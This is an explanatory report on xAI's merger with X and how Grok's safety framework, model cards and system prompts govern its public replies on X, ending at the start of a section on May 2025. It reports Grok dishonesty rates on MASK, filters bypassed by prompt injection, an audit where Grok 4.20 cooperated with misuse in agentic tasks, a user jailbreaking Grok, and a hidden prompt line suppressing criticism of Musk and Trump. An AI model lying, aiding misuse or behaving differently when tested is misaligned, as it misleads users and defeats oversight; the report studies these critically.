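# xAI's merger with X and the safety governance of Grok on the platform

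## xAI, X and the parts that shape Grok's posts

xAI is an American artificial intelligence company, and X is the social network formerly known as Twitter. Elon Musk controls both. He bought Twitter in 2022 for about $44 billion and started xAI a year later, as Ortutay (2025), in *Elon Musk sells X to his own xAI for $33 billion*, recounted. xAI's main product is Grok, a family of large language models: programs that write text by predicting, piece by piece, what should come next. People can use Grok privately, through an app or the website grok.com, and software developers can pay to build on the models. Grok also works in public. Anyone on X who writes "@grok" in a post may get an answer from an account of that name, in the same thread, where other readers can see it. xAI acquired X in March 2025, and SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought the combined group in February 2026.

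*Grok in the Wild*, a 2026 study by Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, counted more than 7.1 million posts calling on the @grok reply bot in the last seven days of August 2025. Over three months the bot answered about 62% of such requests, which at August's volume would mean more than four million public replies a week. The researchers sorted 41,735 exchanges by purpose, using another AI model whose labels agreed fairly well with their own. About half of the users wanted information, 21.7% wanted a fact-check, 12.8% wanted an opinion or advice, and 12.4% wanted something creative. Fact-checks were more common deep in a thread, and users who were arguing with each other often asked the bot to decide who was right. Half of the replies had 20 views or fewer after 48 hours, but this is little reassurance about safety because the replies that cause trouble are the few that spread.

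"Grok" can mean the models or any of the products built on them. Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates media and technology for families, found that the @grok account has different content policies from the Grok app and is more accepting of stereotypes, abuse, hate speech and conspiracy theories. A test of the app is therefore weak evidence of how the account behaves.

xAI also changed its name to SpaceXAI in July 2026 (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*). In October, Musk announced another change, to SpaceXSI, for "Super Intelligence" (Chu, 2026, *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*). Most of the events relevant to Grok's safety on X happened while the company was still called xAI.

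### Before the merger

xAI and X were closely linked from the start. When xAI previewed Grok in November 2023, only X Premium subscribers could join the early access programme, according to the Wikipedia article *Grok (chatbot)*. X therefore gave xAI its first audience. It also gave Grok real-time access to the platform, which Musk called a "massive advantage" over other models in a post that Social Media Today reproduced.

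xAI seems to have begun training on X's posts only after its first model, Grok-1. In its early description of Grok, quoted in the same article, X told users that xAI had not pre-trained Grok-1 on X data. By July 2024, users had noticed a privacy setting, which X had not announced, that allowed the company to use their posts and conversations with Grok for training. Windows Central reproduced a user's complaint of 26 July that the setting was hidden on the web version and missing from the mobile app. The setting's text, as quoted in PhoneArena's *Still no way to stop Grok's AI training on your X posts*, described xAI as "our service provider". That wording made xAI a contractor to X, nearly the reverse of the ownership that followed.

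In January 2025 The Verge reported, citing unnamed sources, that all of xAI's employees were also employees of X, with X laptops and access to X's code. SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk’s xAI acquires X at $33B valuation* (2025) repeated that account when it covered the deal. If the account is right, there was already little practical separation between the two companies while they were still legally separate.

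### The deal of 28 March 2025

Musk announced on X that xAI had acquired X entirely in stock. He valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion ($45 billion less $12 billion of debt). At those values, X's owners would hold about 29% of the combined $113 billion company. Musk controlled both the buyer and the seller, so independent parties did not negotiate these values. SiliconANGLE compared the $80 billion with xAI's reported $50 billion valuation in its last funding round of 2024 and the $75 billion valuation at which xAI was reportedly seeking new money in February 2025.

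Musk said he merged the two companies to "combine the data, models, compute, distribution and talent." Reporters saw financial reasons too. Bensinger (2025) noted in *Musk's social media firm X bought by his AI company* that the deal let Musk's co-investors in X share in the value of the AI company. An article in SiliconANGLE suggested that the merger might help xAI raise money, since xAI had told investors in November 2024 that it was on course for only about $100 million in annual sales.

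How much did the deal change for Grok's behaviour on X? Probably not much at first. Ortutay wrote that it was unclear whether users would notice anything, because xAI already trained on their posts and paying users already had the chatbot. What the deal did change was the corporate structure:

- Before 28 March 2025, Musk controlled two separate groups. X Holdings Corp. sat above X Corp., the American company that operates X. xAI was the other group, and its operating company was X.AI LLC.
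- From 28 March 2025, X.AI Holdings Corp. owned both. Beneath it, X.AI Corp. owned X.AI LLC, which offered Grok, and X Holdings Corp. still sat above X Corp.
- From 2 February 2026, SpaceX owned X.AI Holdings, which became an LLC. X.AI LLC and X Corp. continued beneath it as separate companies.
- By 27 October 2026, a Nevada company called SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC was offering Grok to individual users. It is probably X.AI LLC under a new name, but that is an inference. X Corp. is its sister company.

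SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the draft prospectus for its share sale, gives the dates of both acquisitions and treats them as deals between companies already under common control. Davis Polk, the law firm that advised on a $2 billion loan to X.AI LLC, described the layer beneath the holding company in *xAI $2 billion term loan facility*. The newest name comes from SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026). X also has an Irish company, X Internet Unlimited Company in Dublin, which is the contracting party for the European Union and the United Kingdom under X's developer agreement.

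None of these transactions dissolved the operating companies. On 12 May 2025, six weeks after the merger, xAI (2025) told users in its consumer FAQ that it was "a separate company from X Corp." X Corp. and X.AI LLC were still separate plaintiffs in a suit against Apple and OpenAI on the day SpaceX's purchase took effect, according to the caption of a brief from OpenAI (2026). People who use the Grok app agree to xAI's terms, while people who use Grok on X agree to X's. Under xAI's privacy policy of 11 October 2026, as reported by ConductAtlas, a site that archives companies' terms, X's policy and terms cover Grok on X, "not this xAI Privacy Policy". These contracts with users concern accounts and data and do not settle which company is responsible for what the model writes, though they suggest where each company would like users to send complaints.

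### How a public reply comes about

Suppose someone arguing about a photograph on X writes "@grok is this real?" A model receives a block of text, computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, picks one and repeats until the reply is complete. In symbols, it draws a reply *y* from a distribution *P*(*y* | *s*, *c*, *q*; *θ*). Here *θ* stands for the weights, the billions of numbers set by training; *s* for the system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed ahead of the user's message; *c* for posts and web pages supplied as context; and *q* for the user's question. Training changes *θ*, but editing *s* or *c* also changes what the model is likely to write, without changing *θ*. Filters, the publishing account and the platform's features either act on *y* after the model produces it or determine who can ask a question.

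| Part | Who can change it | How fast | Retraining needed? | Documented or inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | xAI | Weeks to months | Yes | Developer documented, time inferred |
| Later training | xAI, partly with data from X | Weeks | Yes | Documented |
| System prompt | xAI staff | Minutes to hours | No | Edits documented, time inferred |
| Posts and web pages fed in | Anyone who posts; X supplies the posts; xAI sets up the search | Seconds | No | Supply documented, xAI's role inferred |
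| Filters | xAI in its own app; unclear on X | Hours to days | Not of the main model | Mostly inferred |
| The @grok account | xAI; X can presumably remove posts | Minutes | No | xAI's power documented, X's and the time inferred |
| Buttons, paid limits, ranking | X and xAI, in unclear proportions | Hours to days | Not for buttons or limits; perhaps for ranking | Mostly inferred |

Pre-training is the long first stage, in which the model learns from a very large body of text. xAI says this is mostly public web data, from which it first removes some material, such as violent content. Grok-1 had 314 billion weights. The next stages are fine-tuning, which uses smaller sets of chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for preferred answers. In a post reproduced in PCWPlus' *Névleg is összeolvadt a SpaceX és az xAi*, Musk wrote on 25 May 2026 that a new foundation model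 had finished training, fine-tuning was under way, reinforcement learning would begin in a few days, and release was two to three weeks away. Grok 4.5 was due to reach the public on 9 July, according to PYMNTS's *SpaceX Readies Expansion of Grok AI Model* (2026). If that was the same model, which Musk's post does not establish, the last stages took over six weeks.

New versions of Grok now come out quickly. Grok 4.6 was released on 12 August (SiliconANGLE, *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities*, 2026) and Grok 4.7 on 21 September (Deutscher, *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*, 2026). Gaps of five or six weeks suggest that some versions are existing models trained further, although xAI may also train several models in parallel.

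X contributes data to this training. Its help page about Grok tells users that X may share their public posts, the engagement on those posts and their conversations with Grok so that xAI can train and fine-tune its models. X lists keeping Grok "politically unbiased" as one purpose. Users can opt out. It is hard to tell from outside how much X's data matters, since xAI discloses little about it. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report*, part of an index that scores AI developers on disclosure, gave xAI zero on whether it discloses the main sources of usage data in its training.

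The system prompt is far easier to change because it is ordinary text. The reply bot's prompt includes the sentence "You are extremely skeptical," according to The Verge's May 2025 report *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts*. One person can alter the prompt. In a post that the programmer Simon Willison quoted, Igor Babuschkin of xAI attributed a controversial change to an employee who had made it "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". xAI also changes the prompt to fix problems. After Grok 4 was found in July 2025 to be searching for Musk's views before giving its own opinion, xAI added an instruction calling for independent analysis, which Willison found in the published files.

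xAI is unusual among AI companies in publishing its prompts, which lets outsiders check its account of events. This check is limited because xAI copied the prompts into the public collection by hand. Willison urged the company to make the collection update automatically whenever a new prompt went live. As of September 2026, SpaceXAI had not updated the prompts it published on GitHub, a site for sharing code, since 18 November 2025, although it had released at least two new models in that time. The reply bot's instructions may have stayed the same for those ten months, but it is more likely that the public copy is out of date.

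Nobody fully controls the context. X explains on its help page that the model can choose, for each question, whether to search public posts and the web. ConductAtlas quotes xAI's privacy policy as confirming that X supplies the posts, and ConductAtlas also has a passage under which the service uses follower counts, views, likes and replies. The way people use the bot suggests that the model receives the thread itself too, since it could not otherwise answer a question like "is this real?" So a stranger's post can influence a reply seconds after it appears, and so can material on the web. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it had none, so it searched the internet and picked up a viral meme about itself, though no one at xAI or X had changed anything that day to cause this.

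There is little public information about filters. In its FAQ, xAI mentions safety tools and automated classifiers (smaller programs that flag prohibited content), but that page is for users of the app and the website, and it refers X users to X's help centre. Common Sense Media found a difference between the app and the bot, which could come from separate filters, separate prompts or both. It is also unclear why 38% of requests to the bot went unanswered in the study by Mei and colleagues. Usage limits probably account for some of these, and filters may account for others.

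The reply then appears under the @grok account as a post like any other. Mei and colleagues note that xAI has temporarily switched off access to the model or to certain features in response to public backlash. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, directs people who see harmful Grok content on X to the platform's own reporting tools. X can presumably delete such a post without changing the model.

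Buttons, subscriptions and ranking determine who can ask Grok a question on X and who sees the answer. Users can mention @grok or press a button on any post that opens an explanation in a private window, so the same question can produce a public or a private answer. In early August 2025 the reply bot became available to everyone on X, with tighter limits for people who do not pay. Mei and colleagues attribute that decision to xAI, although it concerned a feature of X. They may be using the names loosely, but xAI also handles the code for X's main feed, at least publicly. SpaceXAI publishes that code in the same GitHub collection as the Grok prompts and updated it as recently as 10 September 2026. X lists its recommendations as a feature "powered by Grok". An xAI model therefore helps determine what people see on X. It may also affect how many people see the bot's own replies, though no document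 confirms this.

### What a safety framework promises

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which a developer of the most capable AI models sets out in advance the severe harms it will test for, the results it would consider unacceptable and the measures it would then take. The harms are typically help with biological or chemical weapons, major cyberattacks and loss of human control over the model. In May 2024, xAI and 15 other companies promised to publish such frameworks when they signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul that Britain and South Korea hosted. The frameworks were due before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The signatories agreed to define the point at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model or system if they could not keep the risk below that point. They also agreed to assign responsibility for this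 work inside their organisations. The commitments are voluntary, and each company sets its own thresholds.

The phrase "model or system" can be read in two ways. Under the narrow reading, a company tests the weights only before release, with the prompt in use at the time. Under the broad reading, the prompt, search tools and surrounding features are part of the system, and the company tests again when they change. The narrow reading leaves those later changes untested. A company that offers its model only through its own app can close that gap itself, but for Grok on X, some of the parts that can change within hours formally belong to a different company.

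The prompt changes of early 2025, the antisemitic posts of that July and the sexualised image edits of the following winter began in more than one part of the system. Each raises the question of whether xAI's framework covers Grok as people use it on X or only the underlying model. Each also raises the question of whether the company that trained the model, the company that runs the platform or the parent that owns both is responsible when a product decision on X shapes the model's behaviour.

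## xAI's safety framework and what its text covers

xAI has published four versions of its safety framework. A draft came out in February 2025. xAI (2025) dated its successor, the *Risk Management Framework*, 20 August 2025. xAI (2025) followed on 30 December with the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*, and a rewritten text under the same title, by xAI (2026), took effect on 30 June 2026. xAI cited the June text when it released Grok 4.6 that August, and no later version seems to have appeared by early December.

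Outsiders learn how xAI applies the framework mostly from its model cards, the reports in which a developer describes a model and gives its test results.

### The publication record

In the draft, xAI said it expected the policy to apply to future models "not currently in development". In a data disclosure attached to the December 2025 version, xAI said that it began training Grok 4 around September 2024, five months before the draft. The draft therefore did not cover Grok 4, although xAI did not release it until July 2025. Nor did it cover Grok Code Fast 1 and Grok 4 Fast, which came out later but had also begun training before the draft. Of the models in that disclosure, only Grok 4.1 started training late enough to be covered.

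The draft did not set the limits that xAI had promised in Seoul. Beside each benchmark (a standard set of test questions), xAI printed the placeholder "X%" and a suggested figure, such as 15% on a virology test or a lying rate below 50% on MASK, a test of honesty under pressure.

xAI also planned to publish an update within three months, which meant May 2025. It was about three months late. In the meantime it released Grok 4 without a safety report, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, pointed out on 17 July. Willison noticed the missing card too, and thought xAI would have to do much better if it wanted developers to build on Grok. The release broke no written rule of xAI's own, since the only rule was a draft that did not apply to the model. But people could use Grok 4 for more than a month before xAI gave any public account of how it had tested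 the model for safety.

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) appeared on 20 August, the same day as the finished framework. Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes the blog AI Lab Watch, examined both documents soon afterwards. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, noted that the card at first credited the UK AI Security Institute with outside tests of Grok 4's hacking ability. xAI removed the institute's name a day or two later, left the card's date unchanged, and kept the claim that third-party testing had found the model weaker than a human professional. He did not know why. Another correction came in November, when xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) disclosed that earlier cards had reported refusal rates for English prompts only, although xAI had described the test as covering six languages.

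### What changed from version to version

| | February 2025 draft | August 2025 | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Future models not yet in development | AI models such as Grok | AI models such as Grok | Frontier models such as Grok |
| Main risks | Malicious use, loss of control | Malicious use, loss of control | Malicious use, loss of control | Mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation |
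| Scale of catastrophe | Over 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage | Over 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | No figure |
| Numerical limits | Suggestions only | Under 1 in 20 restricted queries answered; under 1 in 2 dishonest on MASK | Same two limits | None |
| Role of X | None | Real-world testing and public feedback | The same, and risk owners watch comments | Comments on X can reveal incidents |

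xAI weakened some of its commitments after the draft. In February, it wrote that it "would immediately notify" law enforcement if it learned of an imminent threat of serious harm. In August, it wrote that it might do so if it judged this warranted. It also changed "would" to "may" in its commitment to shut down a system that was making a catastrophe more likely. The draft had counted xAI's safeguards as adequate only if the model's scores stayed within the stated thresholds. xAI replaced that sentence with a looser passage about balancing "various factors" in deployment decisions.

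The December version is nearly identical to the August one. It mainly adds the definition of catastrophic risk from SB 53, California's law on frontier AI transparency, and a declaration that the framework complies with that law. The definition covers a single incident in which a model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. xAI also gave its "risk owners", the staff responsible for particular risks, the new duties of carrying out periodic audits and watching for critical incidents, partly by monitoring public comments on X. The draft had proposed one owner each for weapons of mass destruction, cyber risks and loss of control, but none of the later versions specifies who is responsible for which risk.

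The June 2026 text is a more thorough rewrite and takes much of its vocabulary from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. xAI now commits to a full risk assessment at least once a year. It describes how it identifies and analyses risks and decides whether they are acceptable, and it makes that decision "a precondition for release". This is stricter on its face than the August and December versions, in which xAI said the benefits of a release might conceivably outweigh the risks identified by a benchmark. However, those versions contained two numbers that outsiders could check a release against. The June text refers to thresholds, risk tiers and safety margins without stating any, so outsiders can no longer make that check.

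xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) reports that the model "scores below the FAIF safety thresholds" on hazardous biology and chemistry, and cites the June framework as the document that defines them. The framework's public text contains no such thresholds. They may exist in an internal document, but readers would then have to take xAI's word for both the limit and the result.

In versions of its safety framework up to December 2025, xAI also said staff could report breaches of the framework anonymously, with protection from retaliation. In June 2026, a former xAI engineer alleged that the company fired him after he raised concerns about Grok's safety (Mullick, 2026, *Former xAI engineer alleges he was fired after raising Grok safety concerns*). It is unclear whether he had used the framework's reporting channel.

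### What the MASK limit lets through

For ten months, xAI's only numerical limit on loss of control was a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a benchmark of 1,000 questions. The tester asks each question in a situation that gives the model a reason to lie, then asks about the same fact in a neutral setting to find out what the model believes, and compares the answers. Stein-Perlman gives the example of a model playing a marketing assistant at the San Diego Zoo when a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. It counts as a lie if the model says yes in that role but no when asked plainly.

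The dishonesty rate is

*D* = (questions on which the model has a consistent belief and contradicts it) ÷ (all questions).

xAI's criterion was *D* < 0.5, so a model could lie on 499 of the 1,000 questions and pass. The formula is more lenient than it looks, because the remaining 501 answers need not be honest. Evasions, refusals and questions on which the model has no stable belief all count in its favour. Stein-Perlman cites a result for Grok 2 of 63% lies, 14% honest answers and 23% everything else. Suppose a later model dodged 40% of the questions, lied on 49.9% and answered honestly on 10.1%. It would meet the criterion while telling about five lies for every honest answer.

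| Model | Date of card | Dishonesty rate | Version of the test | Under 1 in 2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | August 2025 | 43% | MASK | Yes |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | 71.9% | MASK | No |
| Grok 4 Fast, reasoning | September 2025 | 47% | MASK | Yes |
| Grok 4 Fast, no reasoning | September 2025 | 63% | MASK | No |
| Grok 4.1, reasoning | November 2025 | 49% | MASK | Yes |
| Grok 4.1, no reasoning | November 2025 | 46% | MASK | Yes |
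| Grok 4.20 | April 2026 | 27% | Modified MASK | Yes |
| Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | 0.67% | Obvious role-play excluded | Limit no longer in the framework |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | 1.90% | Obvious role-play excluded | Limit no longer in the framework |

MASK deliberately gives the model a motive to lie, which most questions to the @grok reply bot do not, so these figures don't estimate how often Grok lies on X. The reasoning version of Grok 4.1 came in under the limit by only about ten of the 1,000 questions. If one treats those questions as a random sample of possible ones, the standard error is √(0.49 × 0.51 ÷ 1,000), or about 1.6 percentage points, and a model whose true rate was exactly 50% would score 49% or lower roughly a quarter of the time. xAI had no rule about margins of error until the June 2026 version of its framework, which mentions a margin but doesn't give its size.

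xAI exceeded the limit within a week of setting it. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), dated 26 August, gave a rate of 71.9% for a model built for programming. xAI argued that this was no serious concern because it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. It also considered the overall risk low because the model was weaker than Grok 4 at potentially dangerous tasks. Those are reasonable things to weigh, but the criterion had no exception for programming models, and the same card concedes that customers could use this one for general chat. xAI could have invoked the clause about benefits outweighing risks. It did not do so, and it did not mention that the score was over the limit.

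xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) describes a cheaper model that can skip its reasoning step when speed matters. Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, a catalogue page for cloud customers, lists the model's dishonesty rate as 47% with reasoning and 63% without. Whether xAI met its criterion therefore depended on a setting that a developer could change, and the framework did not specify which setting should count.

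The later scores look far better, partly because xAI changed the test. For Grok 4.5 and 4.6, it stopped counting answers in which the model is obviously playing a role and knows it. That is a fair correction to the zoo example, where the model may be doing what a scriptwriter would do. But the drop from 27% to 0.67% is weak evidence of how much more honest the model became, since xAI did not publish a score for the newer models under the earlier method. The excluded answers may matter most for a bot on X, because a system prompt can assign the bot a persona and readers of a public reply do not see the prompt. An answer that the test treats as role-play could look sincere in a thread. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) also changed the status of the result, calling it "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result".

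Stein-Perlman thinks 50% is too high, but his main objection is that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic loss of control. The test measures whether a model will say something false when its instructions push it to. He worries about a model with its own goals that behaves well during tests so that people will trust and deploy it, and such a model could get an excellent MASK score. He would rather xAI use measures that assume a model might be untrustworthy and try to catch or contain it. xAI had not replied when he reposted the piece.

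This criticism of MASK as a measure of loss of control seems right, and xAI partly conceded it in August when it warned that a model may change its behaviour if it recognises a test. But MASK may be more relevant to X than to the risk for which xAI chose it. It tests whether a model will assert falsehoods because its instructions encourage it to, which matters for a bot that people use to settle arguments in public. For that use, a limit of 1 in 2 is very permissive.

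### The limit on weapons queries

The other criterion was stricter. xAI and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, built a set of biology and chemistry questions, some harmless and some restricted, and xAI committed to having its system answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted ones. xAI planned to meet this limit mainly with filters that block requests about particular steps in making a weapon.

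The framework did not specify whether the limit applied when users were trying to get around the safeguards, which greatly affects the results. In the Grok 4.1 card, xAI reported that its filter missed 3% of restricted biology queries and none of the chemistry ones. When testers added prompt injections, text written to make software ignore its instructions, the filter missed 12% of the chemistry queries and 20% of the biology ones, four times the limit. The model behind the filter might still have refused many of those queries, but xAI gave no combined rate, so the card does not show whether the whole system would have stayed within the limit under attack.

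More recent results are better. With all its safeguards on, Grok 4.5 let through 2.1% of dangerous biology queries and 3.3% of chemistry ones, while Grok 4.6 let through none. Both models would have met the old limit on ordinary queries, although the framework no longer contained that limit.

Grok 4 scored well above the draft's other suggested limits for which its model card gives a result. It got 60% on the virology test through the developer interface, against a suggested limit of 15% and an average of 22.1% for expert virologists. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, it solved 43%, against a suggested limit of 30%. The comparison is not quite fair, since xAI removed the safeguards for these tests and the draft did not make clear whether they should be on. Still, by August xAI had stopped proposing limits on what a model is able to do and relied on preventing it from helping the wrong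 people. That can be a sensible approach, since the knowledge that helps with a weapon also helps with medicine, but it relies more heavily on the safeguards around the model.

### A model or a product?

Every score above depends on both the trained weights *θ* and the system prompt *s* used in the test. In the Grok 4 card, xAI said that its primary safeguard against deception and political bias was a set of instructions in the system prompt, and that adding them sharply reduced both. The 43% on MASK is therefore a score for Grok 4 with an instruction to be honest. xAI did not publish the score without that instruction, and a different prompt might give a different result.

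Parts of the framework suggest that xAI had the whole product in mind. The 2025 criteria apply to "system deployment" and refer to "maintaining" a rate, which sounds like a duty that continues after release. From August 2025 onwards, the list of safeguards includes system prompts and filters. xAI also said it might give different features to different kinds of users, such as mobile app users and large businesses.

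In the August and December versions, xAI presented Grok's presence on X as an example of testing in a real-world environment. The public could see and comment on what the model wrote, and xAI would watch and respond quickly. This has some merit, because outsiders can report problems in public posts but usually can't see private chatbot conversations. But this kind of test starts after deployment, uses the public as its subjects, and relies on somebody recognising a bad reply before it does much harm. In the same passage, xAI stated that its models did not show "high levels of concerning propensities" in real-world settings. It published that about six weeks after the @grok reply bot's antisemitic posts. xAI may have meant only the propensities it discusses there, deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in which case it was watching X for a narrow set of problems.

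The June 2026 version comes closest to covering the product. It no longer describes X as a testing ground, but it lists four possible triggers for a new, smaller evaluation:

- the release of an updated model
- a serious incident
- a case where "the model's use or integrations into xAI's systems materially increase risk"
- a reason to believe that the basis for accepting the risk has materially changed

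A new prompt for the reply bot, or a button that lets anyone edit a photograph, could fall under the last two of these four trigger points, but the text doesn't require xAI to treat it that way. xAI "may" run an evaluation at trigger points, which "may include" these four, and it decides whether the increase in risk is material. It is also unclear whether "xAI's systems" includes X, since X Corp. operates the platform. A generous reading avoids this problem by treating "the model's use" as a separate condition that applies anywhere.

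The model cards are better evidence of how xAI reads its own policy, and they mostly suggest that xAI applies it to the model itself. The Grok 4 card covers the developer interface and the Grok website. It mentions X mainly to say that Grok 4 "is deployed by X Corp. on the X platform", and it includes no separate results for the reply bot. xAI tested Grok 4.1 with its "production system prompt", which is better practice than testing a bare model, but it described that model as available through its web and mobile apps and did not mention the bot's prompt. When xAI published the cards for Grok 4.5 and 4.6, it had not yet added either model to X and planned to do so "at a later date", so the tests came before anyone could have measured the models in use there. The Grok 4.6 card also says that extra filters operate on "some deployment surfaces", but not whether X is one of them.

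xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) contains the most telling result. xAI ran an automated audit in which an AI tool builds scenarios that pressure the model to misbehave. In scenarios where Grok 4.20 acted as an agent, using tools to carry out a task, it cooperated with misuse 18% of the time. When the auditors used a system prompt that encouraged misuse, this rose to 32%. The corresponding figures for Grok 4 were 16% and 16%, and for Grok 4.1 they were 24% and 20%. xAI attributes the change to an improvement: the new model is better at following its system prompt. If that is right, better models may make the prompt more important to safety, along with the question of who can edit it. xAI found this in its own audit, yet the framework contains no rule that someone must test a new prompt before it goes live.

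The framework is probably best read as covering a model and the safeguards xAI puts around it at the time of release. It covers the prompt as a safeguard, but does not clearly cover risks that the prompt itself creates or features that X adds later.

### Which harms the text reaches

| Harm | Framework text | Model cards |
|---|---|---|
| Mass casualties from weapons or cyberattacks | Central to every version | Several tests on every card |
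| Manipulation of people on a large scale | A named risk since June 2026, with no measures of its own | A simple persuasion game up to April 2026 |
| Sexual images of children | Not named; refusal of criminal requests may cover them | Filters or refusal tests |
| Sexual images of adults without consent | Not named; same possible route | No separate test |
| Hate speech | Not named | No separate test |
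| Political bias | Not named | Measured for Grok 4 and Grok 4.5 |

The framework is most specific about mass casualties. The August and December versions go through the steps of making a biological or chemical weapon, from planning to laboratory methods, and list the kinds of help xAI wants to block. The framework has nothing comparable for harms that mainly affect a person's dignity, reputation or safety from abuse.

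xAI's "basic refusal policy", under which its models decline requests that show a clear intent to commit crimes, could cover some of those harms. In August 2025 the policy covered crimes that pose a risk of severe harm to others, and the June 2026 wording refers more broadly to "criminal or dual-use activity". Making a sexual image of a child is a crime, and in many places so is making one of an adult without their consent. But the June wording appears in a passage about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which suggests it was not meant as a rule about images. The tests also mostly leave out images. According to the Grok 4.20 card, the model itself produces only text, but on X and grok.com it can use a separate tool, Grok Imagine, to make pictures, and the card reports no test of those pictures.

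The framework covers hate speech even less clearly. The June version mentions harm to "fundamental rights, or society as a whole", and xAI reserves the right to assess other risks. That language could be stretched to include a wave of racist posts, but xAI's staff are unlikely to read it as an instruction to test for them.

Manipulation is the harm that xAI added most recently, and it has done little to address it so far. The June text makes manipulation one of four main risks and defines it as the misuse of highly manipulative models in ways that could cause large-scale harm. It includes subsections on how xAI addresses the other three, which are weapons, loss of control and cyberattacks, but has none for manipulation. xAI had already been using a related test called MakeMeSay, a game in which the model has up to 15 turns to trick another model into saying a secret word. Grok 4.20 won 8%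 of its games against a small, older version of Grok. xAI calls this benchmark "particularly simple", and tricking a weak chatbot is very different from influencing voters through public replies. In the next two model cards after the June version, for Grok 4.5 and 4.6, xAI reported no persuasion test.

xAI measured political bias but did not include it in the framework. In the Grok 4 model card, it explained that a biased model on X could "alter the shape of public discourse". It asked the model mirrored questions, such as whether conservatives are more violent than liberals and the reverse, and had another model rate the difference in tone from 0 to 1. Grok 4 averaged 0.36. Grok 4.5 had a bias rate of 20.4% on a related test, and the Grok 4.6 card has no such measure. xAI therefore recognised that being on X creates a risk that would not exist in a private chat, but it never set a level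 of bias that would stop a release.

### Is the framework only for catastrophes?

A defender of xAI could say that much of this criticism is misplaced because companies write frontier safety frameworks for events that might kill large numbers of people. The Seoul commitments and SB 53 both concern risks of that order. Hateful posts and sexual images are serious, but there are platform rules, moderators and laws for them. A model that helps one person make a pathogen may do irreversible damage, so the developer has to test it before release, whereas X can delete an offensive post, and the harm, though real, is usually limited. Countries also disagree about what speech to forbid, which makes it difficult to set a single release threshold. A safety team that has to deal with every controversy about Grok's tone will also have less time for the risk of biological weapons.

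Most of this defence is correct. A framework should probably not set a numerical limit on hate speech alongside one on weapons queries, and the lack of such a limit is weak evidence that xAI's framework fails at its purpose. Stein-Perlman, as harsh as any of the framework's critics, argues that it fails on catastrophic risk, and the defence does not answer that criticism. He does not complain about hate speech.

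But moderation, which usually deals with posts that users write, may not be enough when the company's own product writes them. A single change to a prompt or a feature can produce thousands of bad replies before anyone has reviewed the first. xAI's Acceptable Use Policy, which also applies on X according to the Grok 4.20 card, restricts what users may ask for but does little to control what xAI's staff put in the prompt. Those changes need to be tested in advance. If the safety framework does not require this, another policy should, but none of the framework's four versions refers to one. xAI can test content before release, since it already does so for child safety. It reported that Grok 4.5 and 4.6 complied with none of the harmful requests in that test.

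The two kinds of safeguard are also less separate than the defence implies. For Grok 4, xAI put its refusal policy, including the rules on weapons, in the system prompt of both the developer interface and the website. If the @grok reply bot works the same way, a person who can change its tone without review can also delete the instruction to refuse. This would not necessarily lead to catastrophe, because safety training and the weapons filters would remain, but a safeguard on which the framework relies would have failed. An offensive post may be the first visible sign of that failure.

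## The prompt changes of February and May 2025

In the first half of 2025, xAI twice blamed Grok's behaviour on an unauthorised edit to its system prompt. According to the company, neither edit changed the model's weights. Both times, X users found the problem before xAI mentioned it.

### February: sources critical of Musk and Trump

xAI had just released Grok 3, which had a "Think" setting that displayed the model's chain of thought, the working text it writes before its answer. Over the weekend of 22 and 23 February, users turned the setting on and asked who spreads the most misinformation on X. In the chain of thought they found an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation", according to MacRumors' *Grok AI Caught Hiding 'Misinformation' References to Musk and Trump* (2025). These seem to have been private chats with Grok 3, not public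 replies from the @grok bot.

Several people noticed the instruction. VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources* credits the screenshots to an X user known as Wyatt Walls, who also got the model to ignore the instruction and insult both men. TechCrunch's *Grok 3 appears to have briefly censored unflattering mentions of Trump* (2025) reports reproducing the behaviour once, but by Sunday morning the model was mentioning Trump again. xAI did not say when it added the instruction, but Grok 3 had come out only that week, so the instruction can hardly have been in the new model's prompt for more than a few days.

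Igor Babuschkin, xAI's cofounder and head of engineering, confirmed the change. He blamed an unnamed employee who had come from OpenAI and had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". He said the employee thought the line would help and added it without asking anyone. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) quotes him as adding that Musk was not involved and that "the system is working as it should".

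Babuschkin wrote in a since-deleted post, which appears in Willison's *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, that xAI deliberately let users read Grok's instructions. Users did read them, and the line protecting Musk was gone within a weekend. The check worked, but only after the change was live, and only because somebody asked the right question. People were already testing what Grok would say about Musk, so a line protecting him was among the easiest to catch. A line about an obscure subject could have lasted much longer. Nothing in Babuschkin's account suggests that anyone had to approve an edit before it took effect.

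### May: South Africa in unrelated threads

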